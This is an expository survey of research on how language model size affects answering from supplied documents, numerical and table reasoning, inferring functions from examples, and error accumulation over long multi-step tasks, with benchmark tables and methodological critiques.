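Within each Qwen generation, correctness rises gradually with size. For Qwen3, it is 0.58 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.69 at 4 billion (in the standard version) and 0.72 at 8 billion. The generation matters at least as much as size. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, from 2023, scored 0.32, well below the 1.7-billion Qwen3 model, which is about a quarter of its size. The small models also came closer to GPT-5-mini on correctness than on faithfulness, the judges' score for whether the documents support the answer. On faithfulness, Qwen3 8B scored 0.83 and GPT-5-mini 0.89.

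Results in English are similar. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 chat models on ten reading comprehension datasets. On the original passages, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family answered 75.8% of the questions correctly, and the best model of any size answered 80.1%. For questions about scientific papers, *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that small models can approach the performance of larger systems when the search is good and the answer has to cite its sources. The small models were still weaker at complex reasoning, and long contexts with irrelevant material hurt them more than larger models. The gap will therefore be smaller in a test that supplies one relevant document than in a search system that returns mostly irrelevant passages.

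### When the text doesn't settle the question

Reading comprehension tests usually guarantee that the text contains the answer. In real use it often doesn't, and a good assistant would then say so. Joren and colleagues used their rater to separate the two situations in three question collections. Even in MuSiQue, a standard benchmark whose questions require several facts, the rater found 55.4% of the contexts insufficient.

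The larger models in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Smaller models, such as Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or declined even when the context was sufficient. Gemma 2 counts as smaller here, though it has nearly four times as many parameters as Pandey's largest Qwen model. All of these models date from 2024, and the contrast may well be different with current ones.

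Adding documents made the larger models less cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also seem to have become more likely to answer when given any text, even text that didn't contain the answer.

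With insufficient context, the best models still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time. In others, the text supplied one fact and the model recalled the next. A system that refused to answer whenever the rater found the context insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's judgment with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%.

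### Larger models are not always more faithful to the text

*FaithEval* tests how models respond when something is wrong with the text. Ming and colleagues altered passages in three ways and told the models to use only the information provided. In some passages they removed the evidence for the answer, and the right response was "unknown". In others they combined two documents that gave different answers, and the right response was "conflict". The rest argued for something false, for example that a branch floats on water because wood is magnetic, and the right response was to choose the answer that the text supported.

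Removing the evidence lowered every model's score by between 13.6 and 68.4 points. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 fell the most, from 75.8% on the original passages to 7.4%. It scored almost as well as the best models on the original passages but almost never detected that the answer was missing. Larger models did better within a family. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 10 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. Size was a poor predictor of scores across families. On conflicting documents, the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8% and the GPT-4 models about 89%, probably in good part because their developers trained them differently.

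Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these school science questions correctly. With a passage that supported a false answer, it followed the passage only 47.5% of the time, while people who read the same kind of passage picked the supported answer 95% of the time. Most users would want a model to reject a claim that wood is magnetic, but the same habit causes errors when the text is right and the model's memory is out of date, as with a company policy that changed last month. The model sometimes answers from what it learned in training even when told to use the document. A model with more knowledge has more to fall back on, so there is no reason to expect this problem to disappear as models grow.

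When the prompt doesn't forbid models from adding information from memory, how much they add also has little to do with their size. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models up to 50 short statements about a topic and asked what they could say about it. With all 50 statements in the prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each drew 67% of what they wrote from the statements and the rest from training. Mistral 7B and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B both drew 69% from the statements. Only the smallest model, Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, took less than half from them.

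Size can even push in opposite directions. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour a word just because it appeared in the context. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and put something misleading in front. It might be a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich") or a random word ("Telescope"). They then measured how much the planted word's score rose:

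Δ = score with the text in front − score without it

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. If one word's logit is higher than another's by x, the model gives it e^x times the probability. Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, an open family from 2023, the average rise followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words. Each doubling of size cut the average rise by about 20% for false claims and increased it by about 16% for random words. In a second family, Pythia, the rise also shrank with size for false claims and grew for random words.

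Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The second half needs some care, because a word can gain more from its appearance in the prompt and still be a less likely answer. Their own figures allow the comparison:

| Text in front of the sentence | Model size | Rise in the planted word's score | Right answer's lead over the planted word |
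|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 111 million | 9.69 | −5.53 |
| False claim | 13 billion | 2.30 | +1.03 |
| Random word | 111 million | 0.82 | +5.54 |
| Random word | 13 billion | 1.97 | +8.24 |

After a false claim, the odds are about 250 to 1 for the planted answer in the smallest model and about 3 to 1 for the true answer in the largest. After a random word, the odds for the right answer are about 250 to 1 in the smallest model and nearly 4,000 to 1 in the largest. The largest model copies random words more strongly, but its stored knowledge of the answers is also stronger and more than offsets the copying. Copying might matter more when the model has no stored answer, as is usual with private documents. Kukreja and colleagues didn't test that, and their models weren't trained to follow instructions.

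Their result for false claims is also hard to compare with *FaithEval*. They count it as a success when a model sticks to Berlin although the prompt says Munich, while *FaithEval* would count it as a failure. What "using the context well" means depends on whether the user trusts the document more than the model, so anyone claiming that larger models use context better has to specify which meaning they intend.

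### Joining facts from several places

An answer may also be spread across more than one sentence of the text. If one page names a man's daughter and another gives her year of birth, a reader needs both pages to say when his daughter was born. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, with one hop for each link.

In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) wrote documents about invented people and companies and had models guess a hidden string, much like a password. In the easy puzzles, the string combined facts that appeared together, such as a founder's name and the year of founding. In the hard ones, it combined facts from different places, such as a relative's name and birth year. A model had up to 50 guesses, and each figure in the table comes from 15 puzzles.

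| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | Hard puzzles, work split into three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion (all) | 87% | 33% | 80% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (about 12 billion) | 87% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion (all) | 60% | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16 billion (about 2.4 billion) | 33% | 0% | 27% |

Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives two figures for each. In the last column, the same model took three roles in turn, extracting facts, suggesting how the string might be built, and making guesses. It was also given the guesses that had failed.

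The main difficulty came after the models had found the facts. Steele and Katz measured separately how many of the relevant names and dates the models picked out, and all three models they report found more than 80%. Llama 2 13B found 82% but solved only 20% of the hard puzzles, even when the work was split up. If a puzzle needs two facts and the model finds each one 82% of the time, it should have both about 67% of the time, so most of the failures must come from a later step. Longer chains were also harder. Working alone, Llama 3 8B solved 80% of the puzzles with two hops and none of those with four.

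Failure to join facts doesn't explain all of that loss. The documents don't say how the string is put together, so the model also has to guess the format. A model could correctly link the daughter to her birth year and still never try the name followed by the year. The results are also imprecise because each condition has only 15 puzzles. A score of 33% means 5 solved puzzles, and the true rate could easily be 15% or 60%.

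Steele and Katz also estimate that multi-hop reasoning has a threshold at about 50 billion active parameters. They call this estimate highly speculative, but it deserves even less weight than that suggests, because they fitted a curve with four adjustable constants to four points, and it could hardly fail to fit. The point at 70 billion parameters comes from other researchers' work. The other three are their own results for models with 8, 12 and 13 billion active parameters, where the success rate when the work was split into roles fell from 80% to 53% to 20% as the models got larger.

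## Reasoning over numbers and tables in the prompt

The answer to a question about numbers often isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work it out. It has to read the right numbers, tell which are larger, combine them, and know which calculation to do. Sometimes the prompt gives only examples of inputs and outputs, and the model has to infer the rule that links them. A model can fail at any of these five skills separately, and they don't all depend on scale in the same way. A calculator or a program can do some of the work, but this section covers how well models do without one.

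### Two treatments and five ways to go wrong

Suppose doctors have tried two treatments on small and large cases of a disease, and someone asks a model which treatment is better. The prompt contains only the counts in the first two rows of this table. The model has to work out the percentages and the bottom row.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small cases | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
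| Large cases | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All cases | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

A is better in each group but worse overall because 263 of its 350 patients were large cases, which are harder to treat, while 270 of B's 350 were small ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) points out that it is a surprising property of averages, not a contradiction.

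A fair comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 were small cases and 343 were large, so the adjusted success rates are

- A: (357 × 93.1% + 343 × 73.0%) / 700 = 83.3%
- B: (357 × 86.7% + 343 × 68.8%) / 700 = 77.9%

A is about 5 points ahead. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 7 points either way, so a careful answer would add that the data favour A but are inconclusive.

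A model can go wrong at any of the five skills:

- *Reading.* It takes "234 of 270" for a result of treatment A, or treats 81 of 87 as 81%.
- *Comparing.* It prefers B for small cases because 234 is more than 81.
- *Combining.* It averages B's two percentages and reports an overall success rate of 77.7%, when the true figure is 82.6%.
- *Choosing the calculation.* It adds up the totals without a mistake and recommends B.
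- *Inferring a relation.* If the prompt lists the 700 patients one by one and asks for the next patient's chances, it picks up only the link between treatment and recovery, and predicts better odds with B.

Choosing the calculation is the hardest of these, because the table doesn't show which comparison to make. Comparing within groups is right here because the size of the case was fixed before treatment and affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the groups were instead patients with and without a complication that the treatment can cause, splitting them would hide part of the treatment's effect, and the overall figures would be better to use. Splitting the data as finely as possible isn't safe either. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) considers whether the conclusion can reverse again with each additional variable.

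### Reading and comparing numbers

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides numerical ability into two parts. Representational grounding means turning a written number into its value, so the model treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal and knows that 9.9 is more than 9.11. Procedural grounding means carrying out arithmetic correctly, even on numbers longer than those in the training text. According to Ni, representational grounding seems to improve modestly with scale, while procedural grounding often plateaus unless developers change the model's design or its training data.

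The evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes from studies of older models published in 2022 and 2023, and Ni's own tests compare three frontier families without a series of sizes. GPT-3's three-digit sums are also a procedure, and success on them rose steeply with size. The plateau may be in how far a procedure stretches. Ni tested 44 combinations of task and number format, some of them arithmetic and others comparison or conversion, at two ranges of length:

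| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 50% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86% | 85% |

Frontier models of early 2026 still got many of the longer items wrong unless they reasoned at length. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 used an average of 6,247 tokens per question, about 21 times as many as with minimal reasoning. On longer numbers, high reasoning raised its score by 29 points on procedures but only 9 on representation.

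Ni attributes much of the trouble with representation to how models split text into tokens. A common number such as 12345 may be a single token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46", so the tokens don't reflect place value consistently. 9.11 may end in the token "11" and 9.9 in the token "9", which would explain why models sometimes rank 9.11 above 9.9. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) gives a similar explanation for errors in finding, adding and comparing numbers. Extra parameters don't change how the text is split, although a larger model may learn to compensate for it.

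However, models do seem to recover much of a number's value internally. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports on comparisons between numbers in different notations, such as ordinary digits and scientific notation. A simple linear formula applied to the model's internal state picked the larger number much more reliably than the model's written answer did. Part of the failure therefore occurs between the internal value and the answer. This result compares each model's internal state with its own answers, so it doesn't show whether small models represent numbers worse than large ones.

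The clearest size comparison for separate skills comes from *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026), which breaks down accuracy on table questions by type. These are the results for four Qwen3 models:

| Skill | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 8% | 38% | 72% | 76% |
| Comparison | 22% | 38% | 44% | 56% |
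| Arithmetic | 28% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Statistical analysis | 8% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Ranking has something close to a sharp threshold between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Comparison improves gradually, arithmetic stops improving after 1.7 billion, and statistical analysis scores stay low. These results fit Ni's distinction fairly well, but they cover only one model family. All the scores are even percentages, which suggests that each skill was tested with 50 questions. The margin of error would then be up to 14 points, so the drop in arithmetic from 52% to 44% could easily be chance.

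Differences between families can be larger than any of these. Llama 3.1 8B got 2% on the arithmetic questions, while an 8B model that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 on R1's output got 54%. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 80% of ordinary school word problems, so its 2% score is probably due more to trouble with tables or the answer format than to weak arithmetic.

### Finding the right cells and combining them

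A table question requires both lookup and arithmetic. *TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by taking word problems from GSM8K, replacing the numbers in the text with letters, and moving the numbers into a table. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay x eggs a day. She eats y of them, bakes with z, and sells the rest at w dollars each. The table has a row for Janet with the values 16, 3, 4 and 2, along with rows for other people, so the answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars.

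Tian and colleagues posed the same 797 problems with about 10 extra rows, with about 20, and with 20 extra rows plus four irrelevant columns, such as heart rate. To test lookup alone, they also asked for single values, such as how many eggs Janet's ducks lay.

| Model | Numbers in the text | 10 extra rows | 20 extra rows | 20 extra rows, 4 extra columns | One lookup in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
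| Qwen3 1.7B | 81% | 51% | 31% | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 72% | 53% | 42% | 66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93% | 73% | 56% | 47% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 95% | 78% | 70% | 62% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 86% | not reported |

The smallest and largest Qwen3 models are 14 points apart when the numbers are in the text and 43 points apart when they are in the largest table, although the arithmetic is the same. The size at which a model becomes reliable therefore depends heavily on how much irrelevant material surrounds the numbers. Qwen3 scores rise unevenly with model size, but without one dominant jump. Scores rise more steeply in the older Qwen2.5 family, from 16% at 3 billion parameters and 21% at 7 billion to 49% at 14 billion.

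Models scored about 20 points lower on the full problems than on single lookups. Tian and colleagues conclude that combining retrieval with reasoning is a core bottleneck. But a full problem also needs more lookups. The tables have about four relevant columns on average, and one of those is the name, so a typical problem needs about three numbers. If each lookup succeeds or fails independently, then

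success ≈ (score with the numbers in the text) × (score on one lookup)³

For the largest table, this predicts scores of 15%, 27%, 52% and 51% for the four Qwen3 models, in order of size. The actual scores were 19%, 42%, 47% and 62%. The match is rough, partly because the three numbers are in the same row, and a model that finds the row once will probably find it again. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the loss comes from repeating an imperfect lookup. Tian and colleagues also read a sample of the answers and found that the most common error was taking the wrong value from the table.

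*TabularMath* also provides the best recent evidence on how irrelevant numbers affect models of different sizes. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues kept the number of rows fixed and increased the number of irrelevant columns from 2 to 10. They wrote each table both in Markdown, which gives the column names once at the top, and in a labelled format, which repeats the column name beside every value ("Eggs per day: 16").

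| Model | Markdown, 2 columns → 10 | Labelled, 2 columns → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% → 8% | 25% → 13% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48% → 20% | 52% → 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% → 35% | 64% → 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | 65% → 46% | 70% → 64% |

The 4-billion-parameter model lost 28 points in Markdown but only 3 when every value had a label. It could evidently ignore a heart rate when the number was labeled as one, but it had trouble matching a value to a heading several lines above. Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost a large share of its successes in both formats.

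Evidence on irrelevant numbers in ordinary sentences is weaker. Ni cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which adding an irrelevant remark containing a number cut some models' scores on word problems by up to 65%, but no recent study seems to isolate the effect of model size. Ni's own word-problem results are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the standard problems and 86% on versions with an extra clause, which should be harder, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26% on the standard ones. Qwen3 1.7B scores 81% on the school problems these are based on, so something in the prompt or the scoring probably lowered the frontier models' scores.

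Scores on other table benchmarks mostly rise gradually with model size. In *TableEval* (2025), the average score across seven kinds of table layout is 61 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 73 at 14 billion, 76 at 32 billion and 77 at 72 billion. The largest model did worse than the 32-billion one on four of the seven layouts. *WildTableBench* (2026) uses pictures of tables, so the model also has to make out the digits. The versions of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length scored 4% at 2 billion parameters, 8% at 4 billion, 15% at 8 billion and 35% at 235 billion. The ordinary versions scored 6%, 8%, 10% and 25%, so the versions trained to reason at length did better only at the two larger sizes.

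On *ReasonTabQA* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial tables, two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 12% at 7 billion parameters and 54% at 32 billion. This gap may not show a sharp size threshold, because DeepSeek built the smaller model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics and the larger one from a general version. Mathematical training may not help much with tables. In Tian and colleagues' test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen specialised in mathematics solved 95% of the problems when they were presented as text, but 15% when they were presented in the largest table. Further training with a method called TabCodeRL raised the smaller model's score on *ReasonTabQA* to 34%, and the method's name suggests that writing code played a part.

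Combining many values is still hard when lookup is easy. *DenTab* (2026) asks questions about dentists' cost estimates. With the tables supplied as clean text, a 14-billion-parameter model got 82.0% overall and the best model, with 32 billion, got 83.4%. One type of question requires the model to check a stated total, which takes several steps of arithmetic. On that type the best score was only 55.1%, and the next best was 44.9%. (Long running sums raise problems of their own, which have more to do with the number of steps.)

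Tables may also lack a number that the question needs, or contain two that conflict. Tian and colleagues warned the models of this and counted how often they rejected such questions. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters detected 67 to 70% of missing values but only 28 to 35% of contradictions. GPT-4 detected 21% of contradictions and DeepSeek-V3 detected 68%. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters rejected most questions, so it scored higher than nearly all the other models, with 79% for missing values and 70% for contradictions, but solved only 6% of the sound problems in the same test.

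### Choosing the right calculation

In the two-treatment example, a model can get all the arithmetic right and still recommend the wrong treatment. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on statistical traps of this kind. The benchmark has 15 kinds of problem, including Simpson's paradox, each with five simulated datasets of more than 500 records. The models received the raw data in the prompt, and GPT-4o marked their answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain.

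Size made almost no difference in the one model family tested at two sizes. Llama 3.1 scored 17.9% on average at 8 billion parameters and 19.8% at 70 billion. On the group of problems that includes Simpson's paradox, the smaller model scored 18.5% and the larger 17.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 17.3% on that group, and o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 41.4%. All of these models now have more capable successors.

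The questions had five levels of difficulty, which differed only in how much help they gave. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question named the variable to adjust for, asked for adjusted rates with confidence intervals, and asked whether the paradox was present. The hardest asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. Across all 15 kinds of problem, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 31% on the easiest questions to 5% on the hardest, and o4-mini fell from 61% to 18%. Some of that drop may come from the marking, since a model that doesn't know it should report adjusted rates will often leave them out and lose points. But even with the method spelled out, Llama 3.1 70B got less than a third of the points.

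That low score on the easiest questions makes it hard to attribute the failures to the choice of method. A model would have to sort and count more than 500 records without a program to get the counts in the two-treatment table. Both Llama models may have failed at the counting, in which case their equal scores are weak evidence about whether larger models choose better methods. When Du, Chen and colleagues let the models run code, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 23.5% on the group with Simpson's paradox and the 8-billion one scored 11.9%. The smaller model's programs often failed to run, so this gap isn't clear evidence about the choice of method either. GPT-4o's marks also differed from those of human statisticians by an average of 11% of the maximum score, which is large relative to these scores.

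A better test would remove the counting. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) contains a suitable item, in which one university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both science applicants and humanities applicants. The model has to say whether the first department is less fair. The item contains no numbers, so a wrong answer can only come from misunderstanding the comparison. Nobody seems to have published results on such items across several sizes of one model family, so it is unknown whether choosing the right calculation has its own threshold.

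Such a test would need fresh examples. The 81-of-87 figures appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model could recite the right answer without analysing them. A model can also see a familiar pattern in data where it doesn't apply. Du, Chen and colleagues gave models real data on research grants in the Netherlands, where men had a higher success rate than women, and asked whether the data showed bias. Every model they tested blamed either bias or Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis supports neither explanation, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields and the differences within fields could be due to chance.

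Labels can mislead models as well. In another test, the data showed that a drink was either good or bad for health, and the drink was named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations. Each model was right in two of the four cases, the score expected from guessing.

### Predicting a number from examples

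The last skill is predicting the output for a new input from example input-output pairs in the prompt, without being told the rule that connects them. Vacareanu and colleagues showed in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do this better than standard statistical methods for some curved relations, without extra training. Researchers have since studied what the models rely on and whether larger models do better.

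*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris et al., 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models saw up to 49 points from each of a set of random curves, which were of four kinds, some smooth and some jagged. The study compared their errors with those of a statistical method that was given the kind of curve, and of a crude rule that copies the output of the nearest known input. As the models saw more points, their errors fell towards those of the statistical method and stayed well below those of the crude rule. The 14-billion-parameter model was clearly better than the 8-billion one, but did not differ significantly from the 32-billion one.

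A plateau describes the results better than the logarithmic law that Akata and colleagues suggest, which they say would need more model sizes to confirm. Under such a law, each doubling of size brings the same gain. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters is 0.8 of a doubling and going from 14 to 32 billion is 1.2, so the second gain should have been larger, but it was not.

The test may also have left little room for improvement. In the paper's settings, the random noise added to each output is as large as the variation of the curve. Always answering zero, the average output, would give an expected error of about 0.036, and knowing the curve perfectly would still leave 0.025. Copying the nearest point can't do better than about 0.036 either. Beating that rule is therefore a weak test, and any difference between large models must fall within a narrow range.

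In some systems, a language model turns the input into a list of numbers and a separate regression program makes the prediction. Larger language models aren't always better for this purpose either, according to a 2025 finding by Tang and colleagues cited in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), a paper on forecasting tropical cyclones.

Variable names matter a great deal when models work with real data. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, up to 100 examples from each of 20 scientific datasets. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. With five examples, the language models scored between 0.18 and 0.43, while the three best statistical programs scored close to zero. With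 100 examples, the two groups scored about the same.

Most of that early lead came from knowledge rather than the examples. Removing the names lowered the language models' scores by 0.34 at five examples. Without names, they also fell behind TabPFN, a program designed for tables, once there were 25 or more examples. Attaching the right names to the wrong columns recovered almost none of the loss.

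Ma and colleagues didn't compare sizes within a model family, but their result matters for such comparisons. A fair test of whether larger models are better at inferring a rule has to hide the variable names, because a larger model also knows more about beams, soils and teeth and could score higher through that knowledge alone.

Prior knowledge can also keep a model from following the data in its prompt. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues swapped the roles of two named variables, such as the width and depth of a beam, so that the examples contradicted the physics. A score of +1 meant that the model followed the names, and −1 meant that it followed the examples. When all five examples contradicted the names, the typical score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 when the variables had no names. The weight that models gave to prior knowledge varied widely; it was 0.81 out of 1 for Gemini 3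 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On one task about soil strength, the models' typical prediction still followed the names even though every example contradicted them.

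## Carrying out many steps without an error

Most of the word problems and table questions so far needed only a few operations. Other tasks repeat one easy operation many times, such as calculating revenue growth for forty subsidiaries. Small models often fail at these tasks even when they can do each step on its own, and larger models generally complete more steps before their first mistake.

### The running-total test

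The running-total test that Sinha and colleagues first published in September 2025 gives the cleanest evidence. The prompt supplies both the numbers and the plan, so a model can fail only by carrying out the plan badly. Four Qwen3 models (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion) each worked through 100 lists, one word per turn. Only the two 4-billion-parameter models fell noticeably short of full accuracy on the first word. The larger models then went many more turns without a mistake, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, failed within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

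A correct answer on the first word shows only that a model can look up a number, because the total starts at zero and the answer is just the number printed beside the word. The second word is the first point where the model has to look up a number and add it to the previous total in one go. Some models may have been weaker at this combination from the start, even though they could do each part alone.

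The advantage of size remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, and also when the models could reason in writing and received ten words per turn. Sampling many answers from a Gemma 3 model and taking the most common one helped only slightly. If larger models lasted longer merely because they averaged out random slips, this voting should have helped more.

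### From step accuracy to horizon length

Step accuracy is the probability that a model performs one step correctly. In the running-total test, a step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. If step accuracy is always p and the steps are independent, the chance of t correct steps in a row is p^t, just as for the parts of a long answer. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half:

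p^H = 0.5, so H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 in the formula gives a stricter standard. The table rounds each result up to the first whole step at which the chance of success is below the standard.

| Step accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 14 | 3 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 106 |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to single-step accuracy but makes the horizon about ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly, which is the illusion Sinha and colleagues refer to in their title.

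The size threshold for a long task depends on the number of steps. A smaller model with 98% accuracy per step and a larger one with 99.5% would perform almost equally on a single step. On a 50-step task, the smaller model would succeed 36% of the time and the larger one 78%. On a 200-step task, the figures would be 2% and 37%. A tester who wants to know how large a model must be to keep a running total therefore has to specify the length of the list.

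Serval (2026) later found differences of this kind between real models in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which gave Qwen3 models a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write its number in the sequence, add two figures, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. From step 173 onwards, the chance per step of a first error in spotting repeated codes was 1.3% at 8 billion parameters, 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion. The three models' accuracies per step therefore differ by little more than a percentage point, but at constant error rates their horizons would be about 53, 430 and 1,500 steps. The last figure rests on only two errors.

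Horizon length in this sense differs from the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR reports, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Steps are also harder to count in practical work than in a list of words. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record of actions may indicate errors rather than a demanding task.

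### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and their results contradict the first two assumptions. A horizon of 15 turns would correspond to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, but Qwen3-32B started near 100% and became less accurate as the run went on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline for agents, models that act in a series of steps. Their average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Among the open models in that study, step accuracy rose with parameter count, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for about an eighth of the variation.

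A decline like this makes long runs fail more often than the formula predicts from short ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, constant accuracy would give 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed 22%. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. That can't fully explain it, because the 33% already counts every run with even one mistake as a failure. Something must also have made the first mistake more likely, such as falling accuracy or longer tasks that were harder in other ways.

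Errors that cluster in certain runs have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all runs are easy and never go wrong, while in the other half each step succeeds 90% of the time. Average step accuracy is 95%, so the formula predicts that 0.6% of 100-step runs will be perfect, but 50% will be, because all the easy ones succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general result, and found in games played by two models that multiplying step accuracies understated how often runs were error-free. The formula's prediction can therefore be too high or too low, so a tester has to run 200 steps to find out how a model does on 200 steps. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), no theory can yet predict how performance declines on long tasks.

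The assumption about self-correction matters a great deal in work such as programming, where a model can run its code and fix it if it fails, but less for the running total, where any mistake ends the perfect run.

### How earlier errors lead to new ones

Step accuracy could be falling because the model's context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100.

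Length alone reduced accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. This effect shrank as models grew, and it had almost disappeared in three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2). But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because the likely continuation of a list full of wrong totals is another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the prompt, which would explain why size doesn't help here and may even make the problem worse.

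Earlier errors had little effect on Qwen3 models trained to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words. Writing out steps wasn't enough by itself, since Gemma 3 models prompted to do so still got worse as errors accumulated. Deleting older turns did help a Gemma 3 model, which supports the idea that the history was causing the problem.

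However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns. The horizon ends at the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes that could influence the model. The length of the horizon depends on the error rate on a clean history, which falls as models get larger. Self-conditioning explains why one wrong total leads to many more. It therefore matters most in jobs that can tolerate an occasional error but not a series of them.

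Serval's ledger also gives some evidence that errors become more frequent even when the model has made none before. In runs with no earlier error of any kind, the 8-billion-parameter model's error rate at spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.1% to more than 1% per step after step 200. This evidence rests on only five late errors on each of two machines, and the later records also required the model to remember codes from further back.

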